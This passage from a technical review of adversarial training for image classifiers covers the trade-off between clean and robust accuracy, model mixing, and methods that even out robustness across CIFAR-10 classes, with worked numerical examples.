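A result from Tsipras and colleagues seems to conflict with this. When they trained on only a few images of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, but the advantage turned into a loss as they added more images. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the loss on CIFAR-10 shrink as the training set grew. Both results could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for weak attacks, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. In the same analysis, the loss remains for attacks strong enough to change the true answer, no matter how much data there is.

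On CIFAR-10, limited data and imperfect training probably account for much of the loss, though nobody has closed the gap completely in a fair comparison. Perturbations within the 8/255 budget sometimes change what an image shows, so part of the remaining loss could be permanent. Results on CIFAR-100 can't resolve this, because a larger loss there could come from having a tenth as many training images per class or from having more classes that resemble one another.

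The loss also depends on which changes the attacker may make. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Accuracy under the worst such change rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy also rose, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Turning a photograph slightly preserves most of what a classifier needs, whereas small changes to every pixel can destroy faint patterns that ordinary networks use.

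### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Developers who already have a good ordinary network and a good robust one can combine them without further training. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities. This works because a robust network tends to have much higher confidence in its correct answers, even under attack, than in its mistakes on ordinary images, whereas an ordinary network under attack often has complete confidence in a wrong answer.

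Suppose a mixture gives the ordinary network a weight of 0.4 and the robust network a weight of 0.6. Bai and colleagues convert the ordinary network's output to a probability of 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the rest. On an unaltered picture of a cat, the ordinary network predicts "cat", while the robust network gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.40. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64 and "dog" 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, so the ordinary network corrects the robust network's mistake. If an attack makes the ordinary network predict "dog", but the robust network still gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.05, the mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.43. The mixture always predicts the robust network's top class when that class leads the second by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, in the robust network's probabilities.

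Few robust networks are that confident under attack, so Bai and colleagues first adjust the robust network's scores. They standardise the scores, push low ones towards zero and raise the results to a power, which increases confidence where it was high and reduces it where it was low. A program tries 512 combinations of the three numbers that control the adjustment on a small set of images. It chooses the combination that corrects the most mistakes on clean images while keeping 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. The attack on the robust network that precedes it takes much longer, but the program has to run it only once.

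On CIFAR-10, the mixture has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.27% and 71.07% for the robust network alone. It therefore gains 1.92 points on ordinary images and loses 1.36 under attack. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rose by 7.86 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87. Bai and colleagues measured these robust accuracies with a version of AutoAttack that they had adapted to the mixture. The standard version gives 70.08% on CIFAR-10, so adapting the attack lowered the mixture's measured robust accuracy by only 0.37 points.

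The mixture needs two networks and at least 25% more computation per image than the robust network alone. Its advantage doesn't come from its size. Bai and colleagues trained a single TRADES network as large as a mixture, and it was no better than the smaller original, although they suspect that the training schedule didn't suit its size. Mixing can't avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness like the one Tsipras and colleagues describe, because their theorem covers every classifier. It can only recover accuracy that adversarial training lost unnecessarily, and on CIFAR-10 the mixture is still more than four percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network.

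### Separate normalisation for chest X-rays

In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) report no measurable loss on medical images, though against a weaker attack. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect conditions such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. They used 191,027 frontal chest X-rays for training and 202 for testing, with diagnoses by three radiologists as the correct answers. PGD took ten steps within a budget of 0.005 of the brightness range, or about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

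Han and colleagues changed the network's batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers, found at many points in the network, rescale the values passing through them to a standard average and spread across each batch, then apply a learned scale and shift. Clean and attacked images produce different averages and spreads, so a single set of these layers has to compromise between them. They gave the network two sets, one for each kind of image, and shared all other parameters. Each update lowered the sum of the losses on clean and attacked images.

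With two sets, they found no significant difference from ordinary training in sensitivity, specificity or the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. This is weak evidence of equal performance, because they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, and with 202 test images a moderate loss could easily miss that threshold. The robust network was less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which appears in only 2.4% of the dataset. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, its results were close to those of the ordinary network but slightly worse for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

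The study also supports the limited-data explanation. When Han and colleagues trained on 1%, 10% and then all of the X-rays, the network with two sets of normalisation layers kept improving on most conditions. The network with a single set improved little on three conditions after the first 10%. On much smaller collections of knee and lung scans, adversarial training with a single set clearly reduced performance.

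Robust training also gave doctors more useful maps of the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Six radiologists rated the maps on a scale from 0 for useless to 5 for a clear guide to the disease. On X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 for adversarial training with one set of layers and 2.69 for adversarial training with two sets.

Anyone who uses such a network has to choose between the two sets of layers for each new X-ray. Han and colleagues report that the network preserves diagnostic accuracy when it uses the set for clean images and is robust when it uses the other set. A hospital would not know which images someone had altered, so it could not count on both the accuracy of one set and the robustness of the other.

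## Unequal protection across image classes

Average accuracy hides large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 twice, once in the ordinary way and once with PGD at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so a shortage of examples can't explain what they found:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
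|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% |
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network had a robust error of 100% in every class. Adversarial training lowered this by 65.7 points for cars but only 17.3 points for cats, which gained the least protection. Cats also lost the most accuracy on ordinary images, where training raised their clean error by 23.5 points, compared with 4.3 for cars.

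Robust error is 48.4 percentage points higher for cats than for cars, and more than half of that gap is present without an attack. Robust error is the sum of clean error, which accounts for 28.7 points of the gap, and boundary error, which accounts for the other 19.7. Among images the network classifies correctly, cats are also easier to attack, with PGD changing the answer for 73% of cats and 30% of cars.

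Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider network and in photographs of house numbers, where robust error was 73.7% for the digit 8 and 38.8% for the digit 1. They also found it when they limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, and in randomised smoothing, a certified defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) compared classes in six datasets. The largest gap in robust accuracy between classes was about 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 on CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, and up to 80 on ImageNet.

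Ordinary networks are already less accurate on some classes of clean images than on others. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below the average after ordinary training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training. In Xu and colleagues' results, the ordinary network's clean error is about six times as high for cats as for cars. Adversarial training roughly tripled both errors, so the ratio stayed at about six. The gap on clean images might therefore have widened only because the overall error rate rose.

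### Equalised accuracy and equalised robustness

Xu and colleagues define two conditions that a fair robust classifier should meet. Equalised accuracy means that clean error is about the same for every class, and equalised robustness means that robust error is. For a classifier f and every class c:

$$\Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid y=c] \approx \Pr[f(x)\neq y]$$

$$\Pr[\exists\,\delta\in S:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y \mid y=c] \approx \Pr[\exists\,\delta\in S:\ f(x+\delta)\neq y]$$

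The left side of each line is the error for one class, and the right side is the error over all classes. In practice, Xu and colleagues allow a class's error to exceed the average by a few points, such as 5 or 7. In their adversarially trained network, the error for cats exceeds the average by about 19 points for clean error and 27 for robust error.

Neither condition measures how good the classifier is. The ordinary network meets equalised robustness perfectly because it fails on every attacked image in every class. A developer could also narrow the gap by making the network worse at recognising cars, without improving any other class. The two conditions are therefore useful only alongside the error rates, especially that of the worst class. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several training methods that aim to narrow the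 gap, including Fair Robust Learning and DAFA. Experiments in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) suggest that such methods can raise the worst class's robust accuracy while somewhat lowering the average.

### Why the harder class pays

Xu and colleagues asked whether the gap on clean images merely reflects lower overall accuracy. They answered with a theorem about artificial data in which average accuracy can stay almost the same. The data has two equally common classes, each following a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with centres equally far from zero on opposite sides. One class is more spread out, which makes it harder to classify because more of its points lie on the wrong side.

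Xu and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier for clean data makes more mistakes on the harder class than on the easier one. The linear classifier with the lowest average error under attack makes even more mistakes on clean data from the harder class, and fewer on clean data from the easier one, for any attack budget smaller than the distance from a class centre to zero.

An example with a single input value shows how this happens. Suppose the harder class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2, while the easier class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier needs a threshold t, and it assigns every value above t to the harder class. The average error is lowest where the two curves cross between the means:

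$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(t-2)^2/8} = e^{-(t+2)^2/2}$$

The left side describes the harder class. It has a factor of ½ because a curve that is twice as wide is half as high. The solution is t ≈ −0.34, which leaves 12.1% of the harder class and 4.8% of the easier class on the wrong side.

An attacker with a budget of 0.5 lowers every value from the harder class by 0.5 and raises every value from the easier class by 0.5. For the classifier, this is the same as if the means had moved to +1.5 and −1.5. Putting these means into the equation gives t ≈ −0.08. The errors at the two thresholds are:

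| Threshold | Clean error, harder class | Clean error, easier class | Robust error, harder class | Robust error, easier class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34, ordinary training | 12.1% | 4.8% | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| −0.08, adversarial training | 14.9% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 7.8% |

The threshold moves because training minimises the average error, and the attack leaves more of the easier class than of the harder class near the threshold. On clean data, raising the threshold from −0.34 by 0.01 would correct about 0.10% of the easier class and misclassify about 0.10% of the harder class, so the average error would stay about the same. After the attack, the same step would correct 0.20% of the easier class and misclassify only 0.13% of the harder class. The easier class is tightly packed, so a shift of 0.5 brings many more of its points up to the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the average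 error but misclassifies more of the harder class.

The average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, while the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 points to 12.1, so lower overall accuracy does not explain the wider gap, at least in this example. Adversarial training also makes the harder class easier to attack, raising its robust error from 17.9% to 21.5%. The average robust error still falls, from 15.1% to 14.6%, because the easier class gains more than the harder one loses.

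In the example, the easier class becomes more accurate on clean data, whereas every class became less accurate in the real network on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues therefore add many weak features to the example, like those in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Clean error then rises for both classes, and they prove that it rises more for the harder one.

### How far the theory reaches

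The theorem covers linear classifiers and Gaussian data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, consider it too restricted to settle the matter. They study a different source of inequality, in which the two classes are equally spread out but one is more common.

For Gaussian data, the best robust linear classifier provably always has a larger gap in clean accuracy between the common and the rare class than the best ordinary one. In one example, the common class is 7.4 times as common as the rare one, and each input has four strong features and 48 weak ones. The ordinary classifier has an error below 0.1% on both classes. The robust classifier ignores the weak features, which leaves so little evidence that guessing the common class is often its best option. As a result, it misclassifies half of the rare class but still almost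 none of the common one.

The result changed when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more frequent than in a bell curve. If one class is common enough, both the ordinary and the robust classifier assign every input to it, so adversarial training does not change the gap. If the centres of the two classes are far enough apart, adversarial training narrows the gap.

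Their experiments were mixed in the same way. On handwritten digits, adversarial training widened the gap more as the classes became more imbalanced. When the task was to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, adversarial training added almost nothing to the gap once one class was five or ten times as common as the other, because the ordinary classifier already failed on nearly all of the rare class. These results don't contradict Xu and colleagues, who studied equally common classes, but they make it risky to treat the Gaussian theorem as a general law. The measurements on real networks are better evidence of the problem than the theorem, which is one plausible explanation for it.

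### Classes that look alike

Cats are probably hard to classify because they look like dogs, rather than because of the width of a bell curve. Tian and colleagues attacked the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set and recorded how a network trained with TRADES classified them. It labelled 262 as cats, 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs and 113 as deer, but only 97 as any of the four kinds of vehicle. Fewer classes resemble ships and cars, which the network confuses mainly with airplanes and trucks.

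In another experiment, Tian and colleagues removed all dog images from the training data and retrained the network. Of 200 attacked cat images that the network had previously labelled as dogs, 119 were now classified correctly. The other 81 were still misclassified, so the resemblance to dogs explains many of the mistakes but not all.

Backgrounds also affect how robust a class is. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat images the network classified most confidently under attack had pure white backgrounds. When they replaced the background of every test cat with white, robust accuracy for cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Cats may therefore be a vulnerable class in CIFAR-10 partly because of the backgrounds they are photographed against.

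Benz and colleagues looked in the network for causes of the uneven accuracy and found little. They compared the pattern of accuracy across the CIFAR-10 classes in several architectures, and every similarity score was above 0.93, where 1 means identical patterns. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the penalty on large weights made even less difference. Since different networks have trouble with the same classes, the cause probably lies mostly in the images.

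Which class is weakest, and so needs extra protection, can still depend on how the images are altered. Benz and colleagues also tested a network on images with added frost, fog, blur and other natural damage. Cats were the weakest class under adversarial attack, but dogs were the weakest under most kinds of natural damage.

### Weak attacks hide part of the gap

Tian and colleagues tested four versions of adversarial training with five attacks. Cars had the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest in every combination, but the size of the gap varied greatly with the attack. For the PGD-trained network, the results were:

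| Attack | Robust accuracy, cars | Robust accuracy, cats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples made on another network | 87.7% | 68.3% | 19.4 points |
| FGSM | 81.2% | 41.5% | 39.7 points |
| PGD | 71.6% | 25.3% | 46.3 points |

Replacing FGSM with PGD lowers accuracy by 16.2 points on cat images and 9.6 points on car images. More cat images lie close to the boundary between classes, where a stronger attack is more likely to change the network's prediction. A developer who tests with a weak attack will therefore overestimate the network's robustness and underestimate how unequally it protects different classes.

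Even PGD can miss much of the damage an attack could do. One of the four networks gave nearly equal probabilities to all the classes, so PGD had no clear direction to follow. Tian and colleagues multiplied the network's scores by 50 before computing the loss, which enlarged the differences between classes. With this change, the network's average robust accuracy fell from 60.7% to 50.4%. The drop was 24.9 points for deer, from 47.9% to 23.0%, but only 3.6 points for horses.

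### Larger training budgets

If adversarial training widens the gap, training with a larger budget might widen it further. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. For a ResNet-50 tested with FGSM at 16/255, robust accuracy was:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes | Standard deviation across classes |
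|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 11.1 points |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 15.4 points |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 17.7 points |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 19.7 points |

The average improves with every increase in the budget, but results for cats and deer get worse. The same happened in the example with two bell curves, where the harder class lost robustness while the average improved. In that example, raising the budget from 0.5 to 1 moves the threshold to about 0.24, and clean error becomes 18.9% for the harder class and 1.3% for the easier one.

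Ma and colleagues also saw the spread grow with other networks and attacks, but some of that growth is less worrying because average accuracy started near zero. Under 20-step PGD, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 had an average robust accuracy of 3.3% and a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Classes can't differ much when the network misclassifies nearly every image. With a training budget of 16/255, the average was 23.9% and the standard deviation 12.4 points, so the spread was much larger in points but smaller in proportion to the average. The decline for cats and deer under FGSM is stronger evidence of a real conflict, although FGSM is a weak attack and the test budget was twice the usual one.

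In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 and attacked it with 20-step PGD at the usual test budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy rose until the training budget reached 8/255 and then levelled off, while the spread between classes continued to grow. Training beyond the test budget therefore increased the spread without making the network much more robust.

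At a training budget of 8/255, Ahn's network classified between 0% and 65% of attacked images correctly, depending on the class. Clean accuracy for chairs stayed close to that of an ordinary network at every budget, but for foxes it fell below 20% at the larger budgets, and robust accuracy for foxes was always below 5%. At a training budget of 1/255, the network correctly classified more than 80% of the attacked training images of foxes but none of the attacked test images. It had apparently memorised the training images, which suggests that robust overfitting is much worse in some classes than in others. The estimates for single classes are rough because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class.

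Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. For two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, they prove that the spread in robust accuracy between classes grows with the training budget, as long as the training budget doesn't exceed the test budget. Hu and colleagues report "critical flaws" in the proof of another of their theorems, which compares adversarial with ordinary training. The flaws include an inequality that fails for small budgets. This theorem also assumes that both classes are equally spread out. In that case the best linear classifier can favour one class only if that class is more common, so the theorem can't explain a gap in a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10.

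### Gaps in stronger models

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) measured differences in robustness between classes in 22 networks from RobustBench, without running any attacks. For each image, the method subtracts the network's confidence in the strongest rival class from its confidence in the correct class, and sets negative results to zero. Multiplying the result by a constant gives a lower bound on the size of the change an attacker needs. The score for a class is the average over its images.

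Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet networks had a class whose score rounded to 0.000. Shah and colleagues found that networks with a higher average score tend to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a conflict between robustness and fairness.

Their own figures allow a more favourable reading. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy, 82.32% against changes limited in overall size, has a gap of 0.333, while an older network with 69.24% has a smaller gap of 0.234. But the stronger network's worst class, cats, scores 0.283, higher than the older network's best class, trucks, at 0.258, so every class is better off in the stronger network. The stronger network is also more equal by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics that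 takes the average into account and is zero when all classes are equal. Its coefficient is 0.135, compared with 0.327 for the older network.

The score also depends heavily on how confident a network is. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks have almost the same robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.66% and 72.91%, but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488. The first has the smallest gap of the 17 networks, 0.111, and the second has the largest, 0.435. Much of that difference probably comes from confidence rather than robustness to attack. The 17 networks are older than the record holders of 2023 and 2024, so the study can't show whether large synthetic datasets have narrowed the gap in robust accuracy.

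### Classes and groups of people

Unequal robustness across image classes matters when a single class is important for safety, even though a class such as "cat" is a label rather than a group with a claim to fair treatment. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has high average robustness but often fails to recognise pedestrians under attack. An attacker can choose to target the weakest class, so average robustness is a poor measure of the risk to that class.

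Some classes refer to people, but robust accuracy on these classes does not measure discrimination. CIFAR-100 groups five such classes together: baby, boy, girl, man and woman. In Ahn's experiments, this group was one of the least robust, with an average robust accuracy below 13%. Benz and colleagues found that a network mostly confuses these classes with one another, and hardly ever with reptiles, for example. A low score can therefore mean that the network labels a boy as a man, which does not show whether it serves boys and men equally well at another task, such as recognising a face. Xu and colleagues warn that a robustly trained face-identification system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they tested only animals, vehicles and digits.

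## Methods that even out protection across classes

Cats gain the least from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, mostly because they look like dogs and other animals. Since 2021, researchers have tried to make the cat class more robust by changing each class's weight in the loss, the maximum size of the training attack's perturbations, the wrong class the attack targets, or how much the labels are smoothed. A method can also narrow the gap between classes by levelling down, which means making cars less robust without making cats more robust.

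### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, Fair Robust Learning. It starts from a network that is already robust and continues training it. The program regularly measures each class's clean error and boundary error on 300 images per class that it has set aside. (Boundary error is the share of images that the network gets right until someone attacks them.) Neither error may exceed the average over all classes by more than an allowance τ, such as 5 percentage points. Training minimises the average errors plus a penalty for each class that breaks this rule:

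$$R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} + \sum_i \phi^i_{\text{nat}}\big(R^i_{\text{nat}} - R_{\text{nat}} - \tau_1\big)^+ + \sum_i \phi^i_{\text{bdy}}\big(R^i_{\text{bdy}} - R_{\text{bdy}} - \tau_2\big)^+$$

The superscript i marks the error of class i, and the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. The numbers φ are extra weights, which start at zero and cannot be negative. After each round of training, the program updates them:

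$$\phi^i_{\text{nat}} \leftarrow \phi^i_{\text{nat}} + \alpha\,\big(R^i_{\text{nat}} - R_{\text{nat}} - \tau_1\big)$$

The rule for boundary error has the same form, and the rate α is 0.05. A class that stays too far behind gains weight in every round.

Extra weight turned out to do little for boundary error. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the boundary error of deer to as much as 4.5 times that of other classes, the boundary error fell but the clean error of deer rose. A larger training budget for deer lowered the boundary error without this side effect. A second version of the method therefore changes the budget of each class, up to a limit of 16/255:

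$$\varepsilon^i \leftarrow \varepsilon^i \cdot \exp\!\big(\alpha\,(R^i_{\text{bdy}} - \tau_2)\big)$$

An example with three classes and invented numbers shows one update. Each column describes the images of one class:

| Invented measurements | Cat images | Dog images | Ship images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Boundary error | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Average probability of "cat" under attack | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
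| Average probability of "dog" under attack | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Average probability of "ship" under attack | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The average clean error is 20%. Cats exceed it by 10 points, 5 more than the allowance, so their extra weight rises by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Dogs and ships keep an extra weight of zero. The boundary errors give the same result. These steps are tiny, but they add up over many rounds. The budget for cats grows from 8/255 to 8/255 × exp(0.05 × 0.40) = 8.16/255. The budgets for dogs and ships also grow, to 8.12/255 and 8.08/255, because the published rule compares a class's boundary error only with the allowance, not with the average.

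### Smaller budgets for weak classes

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead give weak classes smaller budgets in *CFA*. They trained eight CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Around the epochs when the networks were most robust, the strong classes improved with every budget increase, but birds, cats and deer got worse beyond 8/255. Late in training, larger budgets helped every class, apparently because they reduced robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues think these results explain why Fair Robust Learning can help weak classes without raising the best robustness they reach.

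Their method, class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), sets the budget of each class after every epoch:

$$\varepsilon_k \leftarrow (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

Here t_k is the robust accuracy of class k on the training images, and λ₁ is a constant, 0.5 for plain PGD training. If the invented network has the same errors on its training images, its robust accuracy is 25% for cats, 45% for dogs and 65% for ships, and the budgets become 6.0/255, 7.6/255 and 9.2/255. When CFA is used with TRADES, a similar rule lowers β for weak classes, so that training puts more weight on classifying their unaltered images correctly.

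CFA also deals with a problem in choosing when to stop training. Average robust accuracy changes little from one epoch to the next, but the accuracy of the weakest class can jump by nearly 10 points. In one run, average accuracy peaked at 53.2% in epoch 108, when the weakest class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the weakest class was at 28.1%. Averaging the network's parameters over many epochs is a common way to smooth out such jumps. CFA excludes from this average any epoch in which the weakest class's accuracy falls below 20% on a small validation set.

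This selective averaging accounts for most of the benefit. Under AutoAttack, a model trained with TRADES had 21.7% accuracy on its weakest class. Changing only the budgets and β raised this to 23.8%, selective averaging alone raised it to 25.1%, and the full method raised it to 26.5%.

### Taking weight from similar classes

Worst-class adversarial training (WAT; Li and Liu, 2023) also adjusts class weights during training. According to *DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), WAT evaluates the network on a validation set and updates each class's loss weight to improve the weakest class. The update is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its choices over a whole run do nearly as well as the best single choice in hindsight.

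Lee and colleagues argue that none of these methods account for which classes compete with one another. They trained one network on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cats and four kinds of vehicle. Cats were the weakest class in the first network and the strongest in the second. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that supports this argument. Removing birds, cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 lowered the highest robust error of any class from 81.2% to 49.3%, while removing cars, frogs, ships and trucks instead left it almost unchanged at 80.5%.

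Distance-aware fair adversarial training (DAFA) therefore takes weight mainly from the classes that look like the weak one. The program trains normally for 70 epochs and records p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to class j for attacked images of class i. It then calculates one weight per class:

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \Big( \mathbf{1}[p_i(i) < p_j(j)]\; p_i(j)\,p_j(j) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[p_i(i) > p_j(j)]\; p_j(i)\,p_i(i) \Big)$$

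The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. For CIFAR-10, λ is 1. In each pair of classes, weight moves from the easier class to the harder one, and the amount is large when the network often confuses the harder class with the easier one.

With the invented numbers, 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of weight moves from dogs to cats, 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 from ships to cats, and 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 from ships to dogs. The resulting weights are 1.37 for cats, 0.77 for dogs and 0.86 for ships. Although dogs are a harder class than ships, they end up with less weight because the network mistakes cats for dogs.

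For the remaining 40 epochs, the weight multiplies both the loss on the unaltered image and the attack budget:

$$W_y\, L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{|\delta| \le W_y \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In the example, the budget becomes 11.0/255 for cats, 6.2/255 for dogs and 6.9/255 for ships. The calculation happens only once and uses predictions that training has already produced, so it adds almost no computation.

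DAFA and CFA change the budgets of weak classes in opposite directions, yet both papers report gains. With plain PGD training, the evidence favours smaller budgets. CFA's budgets raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 20.1% to 22.8%, while DAFA's larger ones, used without the loss weights, lowered it from 18.3% to 15.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happens because PGD training uses only attacked images, so the model can assign the region around the unaltered images to other classes. Consistent with this, the weakest class's clean accuracy fell by almost ten points. With TRADES, which also trains on unaltered images, both approaches helped. CFA's smaller budgets added 0.8 points, not much more than the variation between runs, and DAFA's larger ones added 2.3. Most of DAFA's improvement comes from the loss weights, which alone raised the weakest class from 21.3% to 28.1%,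 compared with 30.5% when combined with the larger budgets.

### Changing how the training attack works

Balance Adversarial Training, the method of Sun and colleagues, stops the attack on each image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Ordinary PGD takes ten steps on every image, even if the first two have already fooled the network. Stopping early means that easily fooled images receive only small changes. The network then trains on the last version of each image that it got right and the first that it got wrong. A second part of the loss pushes its predictions on these two versions towards equal probabilities for all classes, so that it does not keep misclassifying adversarial examples as the same few classes.

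*FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) trains the network on attacks that push each image towards a wrong class chosen in advance. An ordinary attack on a cat image usually pushes it towards "dog", the class with the nearest boundary, so the network rarely trains on cats pushed towards "ship". Medi and colleagues argue that this strengthens the classes that are already easy to tell apart. FAIR-TAT draws the target class at random, favouring classes that the network often predicts by mistake. Suppose that, out of 100 mistakes, a network answered "dog" 50 times, "cat" 40 times and "ship" 10 times (again invented numbers). The attack on a cat image can't use "cat" as its target, so it aims for "dog" with a probability of 50/60, or 83%, and for "ship" with a probability of 17%. FAIR-TAT also uses CFA's smaller budgets for weak classes.

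Medi and colleagues found that robust networks from RobustBench often misclassified images as "cat", as expected, but also as "airplane". Airplane is one of the more robust classes, so a method that uses only the accuracy of each class would not detect that other images are often mistaken for airplanes.

FAIR-TAT helps most on unaltered images. Compared with PGD training, it raised the clean accuracy of the weakest class from 67.3% to 73.7%. Under AutoAttack, the weakest class's accuracy rose only from 15.4% to 18.7%. FAIR-TAT trains the network on attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer, which succeed less often than attacks that aim for any wrong answer. Training on these weaker attacks probably explains part of the gain in clean accuracy.

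In *TRIX* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2025), the same researchers use both kinds of attack. They argue that strong classes stop relying on fragile features early in training, so weaker attacks are enough for them, while weak classes need the strongest attack available. The loss is that of TRADES, except that the change to the image, δ*, depends on its class:

$$\delta^* = \begin{cases} \arg\max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) & \text{for a weak class} \\ \arg\min_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x+\delta), \tilde{y}\big) & \text{for a strong class} \end{cases}$$

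TRIX draws the target ỹ at random from the wrong classes, each with equal probability. If it treats cats and dogs in the example as weak classes and ships as a strong one, it changes each cat or dog image in whatever way disturbs the prediction most. For each ship image, it first picks "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, then searches for the change that makes that answer most likely. TRIX also adjusts the loss weights and budgets by class, much as DAFA does.

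Medi and colleagues report that TRIX improves accuracy on the weakest class, for both clean and attacked images, while preserving average accuracy. TRIX trains the strong classes against weaker attacks, but because the average holds steady, any accuracy they lose can't be much more than the weak classes gain.

### Firmer labels for weak classes

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* changes the labels instead of the images. A label that gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 pushes the network more strongly towards that class than one that gives it 0.65. In a first experiment, a ResNet-18 trained with 0.80 for every class. A second network trained with 0.95 for the hard classes and 0.65 for the easy ones, with the remaining probability spread over the nine wrong classes. The second network had higher robust accuracy under PGD on the hardest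 class (30.2%, up from 24.2%) and the next hardest (39.1%, up from 30.9%). Average robust accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 52.4% compared with 52.1%, so the other eight classes lost about 1.5 points on average.

The full method trains a smaller network, the student, to match labels from a larger robust network, the teacher. To make the labels, it divides the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature and then turns them into probabilities. For example, scores of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 2. The method uses a lower temperature for classes on which the student makes more errors, so their labels have probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

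### Did the weakest class gain, or did the others lose?

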